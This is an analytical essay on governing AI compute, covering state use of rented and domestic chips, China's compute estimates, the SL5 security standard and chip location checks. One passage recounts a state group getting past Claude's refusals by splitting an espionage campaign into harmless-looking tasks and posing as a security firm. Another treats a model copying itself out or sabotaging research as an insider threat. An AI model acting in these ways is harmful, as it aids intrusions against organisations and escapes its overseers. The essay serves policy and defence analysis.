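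The Covenant-72B training run poses a bigger problem for identity checks than for compute thresholds. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and a blockchain tracked contributions. Providers had no single customer to identify. But participants still had to own or rent their machines, so providers could have seen individual parts of the run, though none could see all of it.

For now, companies have good reasons to prefer an ordinary cluster. Prime Intellect itself used a single cluster of 512 H200 chips to make INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in November 2025, by further training another developer's open-weight model. Those chips amount to about 8 million TPP, below the American licence threshold of 12 million. A restricted company could do work on that scale at one foreign data centre without triggering the threshold or needing a decentralised network.

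## Do marketplaces constrain states?

If a state buys compute from a foreign provider like any other customer, the provider can close its account. This doesn't work if the state instead uses its own data centres, gives orders to providers on its territory, or steals a model's weights and runs them on its own chips, because none of these requires an account with the foreign provider.

### The state as a customer

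In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and began an investigation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The group targeted about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, from surveying the targets' systems to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

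Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its announcement doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so it is unclear whether Anthropic caught the group within days or months. Either way, it acted too late to prevent the successful break-ins.

The group got past the model's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm that was testing defences. Claude could not check that claim. A platform could require customers who do such testing to prove who employs them, but an intelligence service is better able than most customers to set up a convincing front company.

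Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and showed a recurring interest in drone technology. It used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic cut off this operator too, but again after serious thefts, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

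Exclusion from a platform harms some states more than others. China, for example, can turn to strong developers of its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Those countries have fewer alternatives if American platforms exclude them, although they can download the same open-weight models as anyone else. Anthropic reports that public software now reproduces much of the attack system it described in 2025, so a state that lost access to Claude would not have to rebuild all the software around the model.

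### The state as an owner

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on chips that Huawei designed and owns. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch based the estimate partly on satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment, so outsiders can detect compute on this scale even when they cannot withhold it.

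Horinger is large enough for a major training run. If its buildings could work as one cluster, they would take about six months at 40% utilisation, or about a year at 20%, to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch attributes to Grok 4.

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total compute available to China. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which compare their peak speed with an H100's but don't account for memory or software. The estimate predates the American rule of November 2026.

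| Source of compute | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Rented chips make up about 36% of China's total. Without them, China would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million. That is close to Epoch's estimate of about 10% for compute located in China. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI services instead of a count of chips, was also about 2.8 million, though its author warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

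The estimate for rented compute is the least certain of the large figures. ChinaTalk had to guess how much rented compute remains undiscovered, and the four big American cloud firms it asked wouldn't say what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range for what Chinese companies could be using, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Mandatory customer checks would narrow this range even if they never led a provider to refuse a customer.

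Chinese companies rent much of this capacity for their own commercial use. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. The state benefits because Chinese developers can train and serve more models, but it does not necessarily control what runs on the chips.

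Chinese companies can probably use the rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of delays in communication with China, but its argument is unconvincing. The heavy traffic during training runs between chips inside the data centre, and a delay of a fraction of a second in sending progress reports to China doesn't matter. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres.

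### What losing rented chips would cost China

Huawei's output gives a rough idea of how long China would need to replace the chips it rents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

At that rate, Huawei would need about 14 months to replace the 1.03 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's central estimate, or about eight months for the low estimate and two years for the high one. Huawei's replacement chips would otherwise have gone to other Chinese customers, so the country would lose roughly that many months of growth in computing power.

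About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 output depend on high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. The other 990,000 chips are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they provide roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. At that lower rate, replacement would take about two years. Output from smaller Chinese chipmakers would shorten that time, as would growth in Chinese memory production, which Epoch expects to be substantial by 2028.

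Replacing rented chips would also be expensive. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings and power. Building 1.03 million at that price would cost about $81 billion. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour costs about $18 billion a year, so a state would have to spend four to five years' rent up front. Newer chips may be cheaper. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch assumes, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but similar memory bandwidth per dollar. The penalty for using the Ascend would therefore be smaller for the many inference jobs that depend mainly on memory bandwidth.

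Analysts disagree about how much denying China computing power slows it down. The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, argues that China's chip shortage will worsen as demand grows and that Huawei cannot catch up. It calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those exports would roughly double ChinaTalk's total. The same reasoning applies to rented chips, which do the same work.

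The Council supports its argument with the claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This looks exaggerated, because on Epoch's figures a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia makes in 2026.

The market research firm TrendForce (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that trade restrictions have not slowed China's AI sector and have sped up its efforts to build a domestic supply chain. It expects Chinese products to win nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. But a high market share is weak evidence of ample supply, because when Nvidia can sell little in China, Chinese chipmakers will dominate the market however few chips they make.

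A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. A cluster of that size could supply enough computing power for such a run. If each chip ran at half an H100's speed and 40% utilisation, the cluster would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under 12 days. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether the chips and their software can sustain the run.

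Both sides may be right about different periods. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. Cutting off rentals could hurt Chinese companies for a year or two while giving Chinese chipmakers more customers.

Losing access to rented compute would mainly hurt Chinese companies that serve many users and run many experiments at once. It would do much less to stop a single project the government prioritized, because the state could assign domestic chips to it and leave other users short. Denying rentals is therefore better suited to limiting the size of China's AI industry than to keeping a particular capability from its government.

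### The state as an authority

A government can also order providers on its territory to ignore another country's rules. If an American chip supplier asks a data centre who owns its customers, the local government could forbid the data centre to answer. But under the November 2026 rule, the data centre might then get no more chips.

Such orders have precedents outside compute. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Many large companies nevertheless left Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, because they valued access to the American market more than their business in Iran. A cloud firm that depends on Nvidia would face a similar choice.

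This pressure does not work on a provider that buys its chips from Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government is pushing data centres to use domestic chips. The policy supports Chinese chipmakers and gradually removes the main sanction Washington could use against those data centres.

A government that controls a cloud provider can also make it lie, for example by reporting a military training run as weather forecasting or certifying that it is running an approved model when it is running another. Ansari finds none of his twenty inference controls adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities. A foreign regulator would need evidence that does not depend on the provider's honesty.

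### The state as a thief

A state that steals a model's weights can run the model without the platform's filters, logs or account checks. It needs few chips to do this. One server with eight H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model, and even a state with little compute could own several such servers.

Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale, is meant to protect against an adversary that makes such a theft a top priority. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes a billion-dollar operation like the one described earlier. It is written mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research. At that point, the company's model would be worth more for the research it did inside the company than for the revenue it earned from customers, and rival states would have a strong reason to steal or sabotage it.

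The standard is meant to protect more than the weights:

- **Research and software** could help a rival build a comparable model.
- **Inputs** matter because an attacker could plant harmful training data or a hidden weakness.
- **Outputs** matter because an attacker could use them to copy the model's abilities.

The threat model includes dishonest employees, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins, network attacks, and the extraction of secrets from signals such as a chip's power consumption. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, though the first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

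The proposed defence would keep the weights in enclosures on a network with no outside connection, and physically limit how fast data can leave each enclosure. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about six days to extract the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model. At 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about a year and a half, giving the company far more time to notice.

These measures conflict with selling access. A model that answers customers over the internet can't run on a network with no outside connections, and the draft covers only development, training and internal use. A company that wanted full SL5 protection for its best model would have to keep that model off the market. The state then couldn't buy access to the model and would find it hard to steal.

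Companies may not yet have this protection. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, wants them to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, but it is unsure whether private firms can vet their staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips also fall short because their makers do not design them to resist an attacker with physical access.

### Controls on the chips themselves

Export controls can limit what a state owns as well as what it rents. Controls on advanced chipmaking machines and memory constrain Huawei's output even when it sells only to customers in China. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch says, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

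Smuggling weakens these controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026. One route may run through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

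Location checks could make smuggled chips easier to find. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. To fake a location in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it on a machine there, or find another flaw in the check.

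Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software version of location verification would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. Ansari thinks the software version is feasible in the near term, but that a version that strongly resists tampering needs more research. Suppliers could also make chips stop working when they can't prove their location, though importing countries would probably object to a foreign power having that much control over their data centres.

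A location check shows where a chip is but not who uses it. The chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would have passed every location check, because they were supposed to be there. Location checks could help enforce a ban on shipping chips to China, but enforcing a rule on remote access would still depend on the provider's customer records. Location checks also can't cover Chinese chips unless China agrees to take part.

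Inspection between states could cover those chips. Ansari rates it as deployable now because inspectors need no new technology to visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the count with a register. But the state has to let the inspectors in, visits take a lot of labour, and nobody watches the site continuously unless the agreement also provides for remote monitoring.

Ansari argues that controls built into chips don't need to be unbreakable to support such an agreement. A state could open a chip and disable, say, the circuit that counts its operations, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips, and each altered chip could carry physical traces. He compares this approach with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which detects violations through records of nuclear material, inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, but cannot shut down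 a country's nuclear facilities remotely.

Random sampling illustrates why a large operation would be hard to hide. If a state has altered a fraction f of its chips, and inspectors examine n chips at random and recognise every alteration, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. Inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the state had altered only 100, their chance would fall to about 26%, but 100 chips would add little to a large secret training run.

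The argument fails if the state corrupts the design or the factory, a danger that Ansari considers greater than attacks on individual chips. Every chip could then have the same hidden flaw, and inspectors comparing chips would find no difference and no sign of tampering, however many they examined. Some proposals use published designs for the security circuits so that outsiders can look for flaws, but someone would still have to verify that the factory built the published design.

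Controls in chips are weakest when a state's chips are made domestically. A foreign state could try to infiltrate Nvidia's supply chain, but a state already has authority over the companies that design and make chips on its territory. An agreement that covered Huawei's chips would therefore need inspectors in the design offices and factories as well as the data centres. The United States would have to accept similar visits if it expected China to trust the controls in American chips.

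Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, and four more years to deploy them widely. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, the export controls would have to preserve the lead in chipmaking that gives other states a reason to accept the new controls.
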